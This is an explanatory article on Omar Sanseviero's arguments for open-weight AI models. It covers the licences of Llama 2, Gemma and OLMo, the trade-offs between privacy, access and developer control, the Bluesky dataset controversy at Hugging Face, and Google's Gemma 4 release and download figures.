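# Omar Sanseviero on open-weight AI models and their safety

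## Who Omar Sanseviero is and what an open-weight model is

Omar Sanseviero is a machine-learning engineer and a prominent promoter of open-weight AI models, which their developers publish as files that anyone may download and run. He first promoted them at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets. In December 2024 he moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he continued to promote them, led the work with outside developers and helped launch the Gemma family of models. People who worry about AI safety have long argued over publishing models this way, because it spreads access and knowledge but nobody can undo it.

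### Career and public record

Sanseviero started at Google, where he interned with Google Cloud and Google Assistant, then joined the Assistant team in Zurich to deploy models and improve their quality, according to AI Engineer's *Omar Sanseviero*, a speaker biography from a developer conference. By 2022 he was an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, and EuroPython's *Omar Sanseviero* also credits him with co-founding AI Learners, a community for Spanish speakers studying AI. At Hugging Face he helped launch Spaces, a service for building and sharing demonstrations of models, and built up the developer-advocacy team, whose engineers help outsiders use the company's tools. Sanseviero writes on his website that Spaces grew from 500 demonstrations to more than 400,000 in two years.

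His last title at Hugging Face was Chief Llama Officer, after Meta's Llama models. Asked what it meant in DX.Tips' *[DX @ HuggingFace] Decentralizing DevRel*, an interview from his time in the job, he answered "Memes!" and then translated it as "Head of Platform and Community". Much of his work was preparing releases with the companies that made the models, including Llama and Gemma, so he was helping to release Google's open models before he went back to Google. According to the interview, his team's goal was usage, not revenue, and it tracked logged-in use and the number of repositories on the site (2.3 million, up from 780,000 a year earlier). That doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it gave him a professional interest in more models being published.

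He announced his move to Google on 2 December 2024. There he oversaw how developers use Gemma, which they can download, and the Gemini API, which gives them access to models that stay on Google's servers. Google Cloud's *Omar Sanseviero* lists Gemini, Veo and Gemma among the launches he worked on. He announced a sabbatical on 20 November 2026.

Sanseviero's public record consists mostly of talks, interviews and short posts under the handle @osanseviero (@omarsar0 is someone else). His longer writing is technical and consists of a co-written textbook, *Hands-On Generative AI with Transformers and Diffusion Models*, and guides to running models locally and to evaluating them. Conference organisers have summarised his views in their own words, such as AI Engineer's "Open models should run on everyday hardware".

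### What the weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers together with billions of others, and uses the result to predict what text comes next. These other numbers are the weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts them until the predictions are good. In *Open-weight AI models*, Copes compares a model to a huge audio mixing desk, so each weight is something like the position of one slider. The program that does the multiplying is comparatively short and similar across models. Nearly everything a model learned is in the weights, so anyone who has the weights file and ordinary software to run it has the model.

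The file's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. The biggest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights, which take 62 GB at 16 bits each, 31 GB at 8 bits, and 15.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits (quantization) rounds each one to a coarser scale, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Running the model also takes working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is processing.

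Real files come close to this arithmetic. Google's figures for the earlier Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, are 54 GB at 16 bits, which is exactly two bytes per weight, and 14.1 GB at 4 bits, where the formula gives 13.5 GB. The extra 0.6 GB is presumably bookkeeping for the rounding and parts of the model that stay at higher precision. The 16-bit file needs specialised or expensive hardware, while the 4-bit file fits on a good laptop. Willison calls 27 billion weights "an excellent size" for a reasonably specified laptop. Much of Sanseviero's case for open models depends on their fitting on such machines.

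### From hosted to fully open

In early 2023 Irene Solaiman, who like Sanseviero then worked at Hugging Face, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats each level as a trade-off between the concentration of power and the control of risk. Four kinds of release matter for judging what Sanseviero says.

A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an API, a connection between their program and the developer's. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement, which lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. With a gated download, people get the weights after filling in a form or getting approval. With an ungated open-weight model, they can download the weights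 without either step. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and point out that people use "open source" for both ungated downloads and fully open models.

Discussions of open-weight models confuse what the developer releases with what the developer lets people do with it. Llama 2, Gemma and OLMo compare differently on these two questions.

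OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is at the open end of the range because the institute releases much more than the final weights. *OLMo* (2024) lists the training code, the final weights, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved every 1,000 training steps), the training logs and the whole text collection, called Dolma, with tools to show which text the model saw at which step. The licence terms varied at first. Willison (2024) noted that the model and code were under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, while the data was under the institute's own licence. *Olmo 3* (2025) again releases all the intermediate checkpoints, and the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry records the base model's training data as released and its use as documented.

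The institute releases more than the weights because, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), weights are only the "final artifacts" of a long process and are not enough for much of the research people want to do. To study how a model picks up a concept, researchers need snapshots of the model from before and after. To find out whether it has memorised a passage, they need to know whether the passage was in the training data. For example, *OLMo* mentions in a footnote that Meta reported that Llama 2's training data contained questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, which makes a high score on that exam harder to trust. Outsiders had to rely on Meta for this information, whereas they can search OLMo's training data themselves.

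Fully open models have tended to perform somewhat worse than others. In January 2025, *OLMo 2 Furious* acknowledged a gap between the best models and the open ones. By the end of that year, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 rivalled Gemma 3 on tests with long texts, so the gap may be shrinking among models of that size.

### The dispute over Llama 2's licence

Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is a gated download. To get it from Hugging Face, a person has to share contact details with Meta and accept the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. Sanseviero's team helped with the release, and he describes days that were "a rush to get Llama 2 ready for releasing". The form does little to restrict access, because Meta lets licensees pass the model on to third parties if they include a copy of the licence, so the weights can reach people whose names Meta never sees.

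Anyone who accepts Llama 2's licence terms may use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free, and owns the changes they make. Meta set three main limits. The licence prohibits a long list of uses. Nobody may use Llama 2 or its output to improve another large language model, except a derivative of Llama 2. Any company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 2's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.

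Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nonetheless described the model as open source when he announced it. Fortune (2023) thought the 700-million-user clause seemed at odds with the announcement's altruistic tone and read it as a way to lock out rivals. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, welcomed the wider access but asked Meta to stop using the term "open source", because an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The user threshold breaks the first rule and the list of prohibited uses breaks the second.

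OSI is plainly right about the definition. Its objection to the threshold is better known than its objection to the list of prohibited uses, but probably less important. The threshold counts users only in the month before release, so it shuts out a few giant companies and can never apply to a start-up that grows later, whereas the list binds everybody. OSI argues against such lists because nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. People could put the Linux kernel in medical devices and rockets because it carried no such restrictions. Meta's list prohibits work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances, some of which might do a lot of good.

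But once the weights are released, those prohibitions are the developer's only remaining say over misuse, and a developer that wants to meet OSI's definition has to give them up. How much the dispute over the term matters for safety depends on whether such prohibitions work at all on a file that sits on someone else's computer.

Meta kept the threshold in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, but it has since released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model, under Apache 2.0. Willison calls that license "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

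Google's Gemma models before the fourth generation have licence terms close to Llama 2's. The *Gemma Terms of Use* set no user threshold, but they prohibit a list of uses and require anyone who passes the model on to bind the next person to the same rules. They also define derivatives broadly enough to include a new model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that model's release under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, which makes its terms about as free as OLMo's. Gemma 4 is still an open-weight model and not a fully open one, because a licence covers only what the developer releases and Google did not release the training data.

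### What the downloader gains and the developer gives up

Developers can use Gemma 4 through Google's API or download the weights and run it themselves. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked which projects the rules allowed. According to the reply, Google's service terms and its policy on prohibited uses applied because the requests went through Google's API rather than to a downloaded copy. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google stores paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited period to detect violations of that policy, but it receives none from people who run the downloaded weights.

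That privacy is one of the main attractions. A downloaded model works without a connection, and a hospital or a newspaper can use it on documents that it would never send to another company. Sometimes the downloaded model is also nearly as good as a hosted one. Sloan (2026), in *The milestone of Gemma 4*, tested the 31-billion-weight version and found that it read handwriting as well as Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's hosted models. This is one person's test of one task, though it is a task he needed done.

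Someone with the weights can also record the numbers at every step of the model's calculation, alter some of them and see what changes, whereas an API returns answers. Much research on how models work depends on that kind of access. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. Each example changes the weights slightly, and after enough of them the model may handle a language it used to handle badly, or stick to the format of a particular clinic's records. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards too. Some companies offer fine-tuning on hosted models, but the result stays on the company's servers. The owner of a downloaded model can publish the result as a derivative, which others can fine-tune again. By April 2026, Google had counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma.

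Because of these freedoms, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. Meta's policy for Llama 2 gives an email address for reporting violations, so Meta depends on somebody noticing and writing in. The developer also can't correct a flaw in copies that are already out. A fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model is published as a new file, and the old one still works for everyone who keeps it. But a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment in five years, or a business that has built a product around one version, has good reason to prefer a model that nobody can change or switch off.

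It also means that a developer cannot recall a release. Under Meta's Llama 2 licence and Google's older Gemma terms, anyone who breaks the conditions can lose their rights and must then delete their copies. This may well work against a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it does much less against an anonymous user. The developer can't even list the copies, because people redistribute the weights, compress them and build them into derivatives with other names. In the older Gemma terms Google also reserves the right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise", but it can't do this to a copy on a laptop with no connection.

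## The case for openness he made at Hugging Face

People usually give four reasons for publishing models openly. It lets researchers reproduce and extend each other's work, it exposes flaws, it lets people without large budgets build things, and it keeps a few firms from controlling the technology. In his interviews and posts up to November 2024, Sanseviero argued at length that openness helps research and widens access. He mostly implied that it exposes flaws, and he left the argument about a few firms controlling the technology to his colleagues.

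### Research and the reuse of models

Sanseviero's clearest statement about research is in *Open Machine Learning*, a QCon London interview for a talk he gave in April 2022. Hugging Face already hosted more than 30,000 models, along with thousands of datasets and demonstrations, and he thought many more people could be using them. Software engineers rarely write everything themselves, and instead look for an existing library, often on GitHub, and adapt it. Sanseviero wanted people to do the same in machine learning by finding a model on Hugging Face's website, modifying it for their own project, and sharing the result, rather than "reinventing the wheel again and again". He told companies that sharing their machine-learning work "will also benefit you".

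That last claim is the weakest part of his argument, because he didn't say how the benefit would arise. A company gains when outsiders repair and extend its model, but its rivals gain too, and whether sharing is still worthwhile depends on what the company sells. Sharing suits Hugging Face very well because it sells computing power and business services to people who use open models, but a company whose product is the model itself has much more to lose.

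The claim about reuse has better support. In March and April 2024 Sanseviero wrote a series of posts called "Diaries of Open Source", collected on Hugging Face's *dummyosan* page. The posts mostly list new releases and contain hardly any argument, but they show how people were building on each other's work. One entry describes a chat model that Contextual AI built from the published work of three other organisations: a base model from Mistral, a dataset from Snorkel AI and a model from the Allen Institute for AI that ranks answers. Sanseviero wrote that the result had "Claude 3 quality" on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by another language model, though doing well on one such test doesn't show that a model matches Claude 3 in general.

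Another post lists two attempts to replicate a paper from February 2024. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* reported that a language model can work well when each of its weights is limited to −1, 0 or 1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, compared with the usual 16 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would shrink from 14 GB to about 1.4 GB, so the finding would matter a good deal if it held up.

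Checking it, though, requires training a model with three-valued weights, and a finished ordinary model doesn't help much with that. The replicators needed training code and a large text dataset. Nous Research called its model OLMo-Bitnet-1B, which suggests that it worked from the published recipe for OLMo, the fully open model. So this example, probably the best in his posts of openness helping science, depended on more than open weights.

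Open weights are enough for much other research, and academics still depend on them. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (July 2026), Artzi called open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own, while granting that the security reasons for restricting them are not invalid. Sanseviero's argument holds for extending other people's models, but it holds for reproducing them only when the developer also publishes the data and code.

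### Transparency and who makes the decisions

Sanseviero's main example in 2022 was BigScience, a year-long project in which more than 700 researchers from universities and companies set out to train a large language model, BLOOM, together. The Bayes Centre's *The BigScience philosophy of building open AI* compares BigScience to CERN, the European physics laboratory, because the project was meant to build something too large for one group and then give it to the whole research community.

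Sanseviero praised how the project made its decisions. Its members asked the ethical questions about data at the beginning rather than afterwards, and a large collaboration made the decisions, so it was "not just a small group of people deciding on others". His reasoning seems to be that a small group choosing training data in private will miss problems that a larger, more varied group would notice, and that problems are easier to fix before training than after it. He stated only the first of these points.

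He also discussed flaws in models on the podcast *Omar Sanseviero on Transformer Models and Democratizing Good ML Practices* (2022), recorded at the same London conference. InfoQ, which published it, says it covers the limitations and biases of models, the carbon emitted in training large ones, and "democratizing good ML practices". Openness could plausibly help with both bias and emissions. Outsiders can test a downloaded model for bias for as long as they like, and anyone who adapts an existing model avoids most of the emissions from training a new one.

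BLOOM came with a model card, a document that describes what a model is and how well it works. A Hugging Face employee with the username meg posted a version dated 23 May 2022, with sections on evaluation and recommendations as well as the technical details. Training didn't finish until July, so the team was writing the documentation while it was still building the model. BLOOM's licence also prohibits a list of harmful uses, so the model isn't open source by OSI's definition, even though Sanseviero held the project up as an example of sharing.

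Few developers document their models as thoroughly as BigScience did, and the case for transparency is much weaker without that documentation. Outsiders can't tell from the weights alone what a model learned from, as with the exam questions in Llama 2's training data. Researchers can sometimes show that a passage was in the training data by getting the model to recite it, but they learn very little if it fails to. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, argues that open-weight releases benefit from the good reputation of open-source software while offering few of its advantages. He is too dismissive of what people can do by fine-tuning a model, but he is right that a model's weights are the product of its training and don't explain it.

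People in Sanseviero's circle were making the same complaint. In June 2024 he gave a keynote, "Open Source AI Everywhere", at AI_dev, a Linux Foundation conference in Paris. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Highlights from AI_dev Paris*, Ibrahim Haddad, who ran the foundation's AI arm, opened the event by listing the main problems in open-source AI, including "incomplete release of model components". Haddad also launched a tool that sorts models into three classes according to how much their developers publish.

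Sanseviero's "Diaries of Open Source" don't sort releases this way. They include Common Corpus, which he describes as the largest public-domain dataset for training language models, and OpenLRM, whose makers published the full model and the training code. They also include xAI's Grok-1, which came without its training data. Readers would have to follow the links to find out which releases an outsider could really inspect. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* also reports that about half the models on Hugging Face had no licence, so users can't easily tell what they may do with them.

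### Access for people with less money and other languages

Sanseviero's most fully developed argument for openness is about access. In his 2024 interview with DX.Tips, he describes several obstacles that keep people from building with AI and what Hugging Face was doing about each.

Hugging Face gave outside developers computing power and "no-strings-attached cash grants", including through a $10 million programme called ZeroGPU. Earlier beneficiaries included EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes language models, and the maker of DALL-E Mini, an image generator. Sanseviero said this support let them continue their work without financial constraints.

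Lack of training is another obstacle. More and more software developers with no background in machine learning wanted to use it, and Sanseviero said they "often feel overwhelmed" by the field's complexity and speed. He asked the interview's readers for ideas on making the tools easier. The demonstrations on Spaces serve the same purpose by letting people try a model in a web browser before learning how to run it.

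His most frequent argument for openness was about language. Commercial developers concentrate on the languages that bring in most of their customers, but speakers of other languages can improve a model themselves if its weights are available. Sanseviero, who grew up largely in Latin America, spent two years building connections among Spanish speakers. He then helped start an effort to translate Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers used to train models to follow requests. The volunteers worked with Argilla, a company that makes tools for building datasets, and Platzi, a Colombian education company. He called it one of the most rewarding moments of his job and an "Avengers assemble" moment. His team had also organised events where people could use graphics processors for free to fine-tune speech recognition in their own languages.

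In a recurring section of the diaries on data and models "around the world", he listed a Tamil model, a Hebrew one, a family of models for Indonesian languages, Turkish benchmarks, training data in 22 Indic languages, and a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned in 15 Indian languages. Small teams made many of these from models that large companies had released. The list shows that people wanted to do this work and could, but it doesn't show that the models were good, and he rarely gave test results for them.

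Using published weights still costs money. Grok-1, which he featured in one of the posts, has 314 billion weights. They take up 628 GB at 16 bits each and 157 GB even at 4 bits, far more than a normal laptop's memory can hold. A student in Lima or Chennai can download the model but can't do much with it without renting expensive machines. Hugging Face tacitly acknowledged this by offering grants, which helped the people who received them but depended on one company's willingness to keep offering them.

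People can also get access to a model without open weights. An interview about Hugging Face in AlgorithmWatch's *Magazine #2* (2023) describes how models were becoming too large for people in countries without powerful computers, and suggests as one remedy that they could send requests to a hosted model through Hugging Face's API. For people who just want answers, a cheap or free hosted model is usually better than a file that won't fit on their computer. Sanseviero's argument is strongest for people who want to change a model, like the Spanish translators, or who can't send their data to another company. They need the weights, and a smaller model is often good enough for them.

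### Competition, and Hugging Face as "the Switzerland"

Supporters of openness often say that it prevents a few firms from controlling AI, and Sanseviero's colleagues made the same argument. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told TIME that democratising the technology "creates more counterpowers and fewer risks", partly because regulators can't regulate what they don't understand. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the company, said in BetaKit's *Hugging Face’s Sasha Luccioni on tracking the ethical and environmental impacts* that open source was the way to avoid a "monopoly of power".

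Sanseviero, by contrast, emphasized collaboration. In 2022 he wanted people to learn a mindset of "sharing and collaborating instead of competing". In the DX.Tips interview he described Hugging Face as "the Switzerland" of the machine-learning community, which supports everybody and wants to "grow the pie". A neutral platform hosts large companies' models next to everyone else's and helps to release them, rather than taking sides against those companies. This could support an argument about competition, since any one supplier has a harder time exploiting customers who can choose among many published models. But he didn't make that argument in these interviews, and it would be wrong to credit him with Delangue's.

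The best-known objection is from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who published *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* in Nature in November 2024. They grant that open releases can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argue that this does little about concentrated power because people who build on these releases still depend on a few firms for chips and cloud computing. Large companies also shape the software most developers use. Meta created PyTorch, and Google created TensorFlow. When outsiders improve models made with these tools, those companies benefit from work they haven't paid for.

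Alpaca illustrates this dependence. Researchers at Stanford had generated its instructions and answers with a model from OpenAI, and used them to fine-tune Meta's first Llama. The Spanish version, made by volunteers, was a real gain for Spanish speakers, but the original data came from one of the largest American AI companies' models and was first used to train another's.

The objection is stronger for training models than for running them. Somebody who runs a small model on a laptop needs no cloud company and can switch to a different developer's model by downloading another file. That puts some pressure on the companies that sell access to models, though none on those that sell the chips. It also lasts only as long as somebody with a lot of money keeps publishing new models. According to the Open Source Initiative, Alibaba's Qwen is now the most common starting point for derivatives on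 Hugging Face, and about 2.5% of all the site's models are built from it. That share is small for a leader, so derivatives don't appear to depend on any single developer, but few organisations can afford to make the strong base models that everyone else adapts.

Hugging Face is itself a central supplier. If most people publish and look for models in one place, the company that runs it has much influence over what they find, and has to decide what to do when somebody uploads something that others want removed.

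### The Bluesky dataset

That happened in Sanseviero's last days at the company. On 26 November 2024 his colleague Daniel van Strien, a machine-learning librarian, published a dataset of one million public posts from the social network Bluesky, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). He had collected them through the "firehose", a public feed of all activity on the network. The dataset included account names. Van Strien meant it for research and developing tools, and its description ruled out using it to build bots, generate fake content or extract personal information.

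Hundreds of people replied angrily that nobody had asked their permission. Van Strien removed the dataset within hours, as 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reported, and apologised for having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes death threats among the replies, as well as lists that people used to block many other Hugging Face employees. Sanseviero acknowledged the mistake and criticised the abuse.

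Yan defends van Strien's intentions and says that nobody stole anything, since the posts and the feed were public. That is a fair answer to the charge of theft, but it doesn't settle whether people had agreed to this use. Some of the critics were artists and writers, and one comment Yan quotes says that many artists had joined Bluesky to keep their work out of AI training. Others posted sexual material and may have feared losing the ability to delete it. Neil Brown, a lawyer who specialises in internet law, told 404 Media that whether European data-protection law applies depends on how and where the data is processed. He rejected the idea that personal data is free to use once its owner makes it public, saying the law "simply does not work that way".

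Van Strien could have anonymised the posts and explained how people could ask to have their data excluded, as other researchers did when they published a dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts earlier in 2024. Sanseviero's own standard from 2022, to ask the ethical questions about data at the beginning, would have called for something similar. The four usual arguments for openness don't include such a rule. They cover the benefits to people who receive a model or dataset, but not whether the people whose words are in it should have a say.

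Removing the dataset didn't solve the problem either. Within about a week, other users had uploaded collections of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, some of them apparently to taunt the people who had complained. They didn't need van Strien's copy, because they could collect the posts from the same feed. Bluesky's developer guidelines require services to have a way to delete content when a user asks, but an uploader can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

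Van Strien's critics could object, however, because he had published the dataset under his own name on a public page. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, thanked Bluesky's users for raising the issue and wrote, "Let's make informed consent a real thing." A company that collected the same posts privately to train a hosted model would have needed no more permission to read the feed than he did, and their writers would probably never have found out.

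## The case for Gemma he made at Google DeepMind

Six days after the Bluesky dataset appeared, Sanseviero announced that he was joining Google DeepMind, where his job covered both the downloadable Gemma models and the hosted Gemini ones. He made his fullest statement from this period in a keynote at the AI Engineer Europe conference in April 2026, a week after Gemma 4 came out. The talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Gemma, DeepMind's Family of Open Models* (2026), was mostly about what people can do with a model on their own machines, and much less about why developers should publish their work.

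### Running a model offline

Sanseviero began with demonstrations of Gemma. On an Android phone, it picked from a set of skills and played a piano. It also wrote code on a phone in airplane mode. On a laptop, ten copies of Gemma drew ten pictures at once, at about a hundred tokens (pieces of words) per second. He didn't say which laptop it was, or whether that was the speed of each copy or of all ten together, so it's hard to predict from this figure how fast Gemma would run on another computer.

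Gemma 4's two smallest models, E2B and E4B, fit on phones because of a design called per-layer embeddings. In an ordinary language model, the computer multiplies by nearly every weight for each token it produces, so the weights need to be in fast memory. E2B keeps more than half of its weights in lookup tables, and for each token the computer fetches only the entries it needs. Fetching them takes so little work that the tables can stay in slower memory or even on disk. According to the conference's written version of the talk, E2B has 5.1 billion weights, of which 2.3 billion are used in the heavy computation. At 4 bits each, those 2.3 billion take about 1.2 GB of fast memory, whereas the whole model would take about 2.6 GB.

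The 26-billion-weight model is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token. This makes it about as fast as a much smaller model, but doesn't save memory. The 31-billion-weight model uses all its weights for every token and is the most capable of the four.

Sanseviero gave two main reasons for wanting a model on one's own machine. It can be used without a connection, for example on a plane or the subway, and it suits work with private data, as in finance or legal review, where an organisation may not want its documents to leave its servers. *Agent Factory Recap* (Meir Lador, 2026), a Google Cloud summary of another interview with him, gives the examples of healthcare and finance companies that fine-tune Gemma on their own records and run it on machines with no outside connection. His colleagues Gus Martins and Ian Ballantyne made the same argument at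 the April conference, in *Sovereign Escape Velocity* (2026).

Privacy is the strongest part of his case for Gemma. If a hospital can't send its records to another company, a hosted model doesn't help, even if it is better. But privacy also depends on the software around the model, since an app can run Gemma on a phone and still send the user's documents elsewhere.

### Languages, national models and a cancer experiment

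Sanseviero repeated the argument about languages he had made at Hugging Face and added a technical reason. Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to split words from other languages into many small fragments, which makes texts longer for the model and those languages harder to learn. Gemma's tokenizer is based on Gemini's, which Google designed for many languages. He said that someone with data in Quechua, an indigenous language of Peru, could therefore fine-tune Gemma and expect it to "work quite well", whatever its initial abilities.

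He gave no results for Quechua. In a 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, he seems to have cited Vietnamese as evidence. According to Summify's *Google's Open AI Strategy*, an automatic summary of the conversation, Gemma 3 did better in Vietnamese after fine-tuning than competitors whose base models were generally considered stronger. This is the right kind of comparison, but the summary includes no scores.

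In the talk he also praised AI Singapore, which trains models for South-East Asian languages, and Sarvam, one of the start-ups that India's government is funding to train national models. He connected Sarvam with "sovereign AI", a country's control over the models it relies on. A government that uses a hosted model depends on a company, often a foreign one, that can raise the price or withdraw the service. If it uses Gemma instead, it can keep the current version for as long as it likes, though it still depends on Google for the next one. Sanseviero didn't say how much of Sarvam's work used Gemma.

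His example from science was a Gemma-based model that proposed ways to treat cancer, which researchers then tested in a laboratory. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, a Google blog post, identify it as C2S-Scale, which researchers at Yale and Google built to interpret the behaviour of single cells. They report that experiments on living cells confirmed one new pathway. Many treatments that work in cells fail later, so this result does not show that a treatment would work in patients.

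The experiment is also weaker evidence for open weights than it looks, because Google's researchers already had access to Gemma and could have shared it privately with their partners at Yale. It shows that a fairly small model can be useful in biology, but not that Google had to publish the weights for this to happen. A discovery by a laboratory unknown to Google would be better evidence.

### How far Gemma trails Gemini

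Near the end of the talk, Sanseviero told people who wanted "the most raw intelligence" to use Gemini or another hosted model. He told Meir Lador that Gemini's size makes it better at very large tasks and gives it more knowledge of the world, while Gemma is good at following instructions, coding and working as an agent. Facts take up room in a model's weights, so a small model can learn to write a program without having room for all the facts stored in Gemini's.

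Gemma 4 matched the best closed models of about a year and a half earlier, according to an estimate in Summify's account of the Latent Space interview. Google advertised the larger Gemma 4 models as "Frontier intelligence, offline on your personal computers". If the frontier means the best models available at the time, the estimate contradicts the advertisement. The estimate is also more useful to a developer choosing between Gemma and a closed model, though the gap is presumably wider for factual questions than for coding.

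The interview also included a forecast that models as powerful as Gemini 3 Pro might run on phones in one to two years. The summary attributes this to Google, so it may not be Sanseviero's personal prediction. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so phones would match it roughly one and a half to two and a half years after its release. As evidence of such progress, Sanseviero cited Gemma's improvement from its second generation to its fourth, while its largest model grew only from 27 to 31 billion weights. He measured the improvement with LM Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and admitted that it was "not the perfect benchmark". These votes reflect what people like in a conversation, so they support the forecast better for everyday help than for factual knowledge.

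Google benefits from offering both kinds of model. It describes Gemma as a complement to Gemini, and when it announced Gemma 4 it recommended Google Cloud to developers who need more computing power. In *Google DeepMind on Gemma, AI Studio & the Future of AI*, a May 2026 interview at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, Sanseviero's colleague Paige Bailey imagined Gemini splitting a job into 50 steps, giving about 30 to Gemma and keeping about 10, with ordinary software doing the rest. The customer would pay less, but Google would still charge for the most difficult steps.

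### What the download counts show

Sanseviero reported that people had downloaded Gemma 4 models 10 million times in about a week and had made more than 1,000 derivatives. He put the whole Gemma family at more than 500 million downloads and more than 100,000 derivatives. By the I/O interview, Gemma 4 had passed 100 million downloads in six weeks, and on 20 August Farabet and Lacombe announced that the family had reached a billion. It had taken about two years to reach the first half-billion and about four months to add the second.

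These are Google's own figures, and TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* points out that Google hasn't published how it counts downloads or which websites it includes. Google gave a total of over 400 million when it released Gemma 4, and Sanseviero gave over 500 million a week later, although Gemma 4 itself accounted for only 10 million. At least one of the totals was probably out of date. But the billion leaves out the copies built into Android and Chrome, according to Martins.

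By mid-August, Hugging Face had counted 418 million downloads of Google's models that year and 227 million of Meta's (Fortune, 2026). It counted 2,045 million for Alibaba's Qwen, according to TNW. It also counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and 151,448 of Qwen, according to Constellation Research. Google's and Alibaba's own totals are higher, perhaps because Hugging Face counts only activity on its own site.

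A download only means that a computer fetched some files. An automated system may fetch the same model every time it sets up a new machine, while a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. India's health app Aarogya Setu, which uses Gemma 4 to turn medical reports into standard digital records, has over 100 million downloads on Android, but we can't tell from that how many people use the Gemma feature. Derivatives are better evidence that people are changing the model, but many are compressed copies or abandoned experiments. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* therefore counts only those with more than five downloads.

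In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combine data on models' downloads, derivatives, performance and share of the market for running models. They find that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead. So Gemma is clearly popular, but it isn't the main model people build on. These figures don't measure what good or harm people did with their copies.

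### From Google's own terms to Apache 2.0

Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own terms, but Gemma 4 has the standard Apache 2.0 licence. In his talk, Sanseviero explained that Google had heard many complaints that the old licence "was not great" and that people wanted "a proper open source license". Willison had also called the old licence "slightly janky" in 2025, and InfoQ (2026) found that people reacting to Gemma 4 cared more about the new licence and ease of use than about test scores.

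In the I/O interview, one of the Google speakers, probably Sanseviero, called a licence that people understand "critical for sovereign use cases". Under the old terms, Google could withdraw the model from anyone who broke the rules and could change the list of prohibited uses, so a government would be taking a risk if it built a health service on those terms.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, dated February 2024, prohibits content that violates other people's rights, such as copyright. It also prohibits using Gemma for dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, including the sexual exploitation of children.

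Google still applies the old terms to earlier Gemma models, wherever people got them, and to their derivatives. The terms also cover companies that offer those models as a hosted service, but they don't cover Gemma 4. People who use Gemma 4 through Google's API have to follow the company's separate rules for hosted products, and automated systems and human reviewers look for violations, according to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. People who download Gemma 4 have to obey the law and the Apache licence, which has no list of prohibited uses.

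So Google dropped its rules where it mostly can't see what people are doing, but kept them where it can. It gave up a claim for breach of contract, which would have been most useful against a company that openly built a product around a prohibited use. The old restrictions on Gemma 3 are also less effective now, because anyone who finds them inconvenient can switch to Gemma 4, which is a better model. Sanseviero rightly presented the change as good for developers, but in the talk he didn't mention what Google had given up.

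### The two periods compared

The table gives a statement of his for each of the four usual arguments for openness, where there is one.

| Argument | At Hugging Face | At Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2022: people should adapt and share models instead of "reinventing the wheel again and again" | April 2026: researchers used a Gemma-based model to propose cancer treatments and tested them in a laboratory (AI Engineer) |
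| Transparency | 2022: BigScience was "not just a small group of people deciding on others" | None found |
| Access | 2024: software developers new to machine learning "often feel overwhelmed" and need easier tools | April 2026: people will have "extremely capable open models" on their own devices (AI Engineer) |
| Competition as a check on powerful firms | None found; in 2022 he preferred "sharing and collaborating instead of competing" | None found; in May 2026 he probably said "our benchmark is ourselves rather than the competitors" (I/O interview) |

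The attribution is only probable because the transcript of the I/O interview doesn't label the speakers. The interviewer had asked whether competition between open models was a race to win or helped everyone. Another speaker, apparently Bailey, added that the world would be better with more open models.

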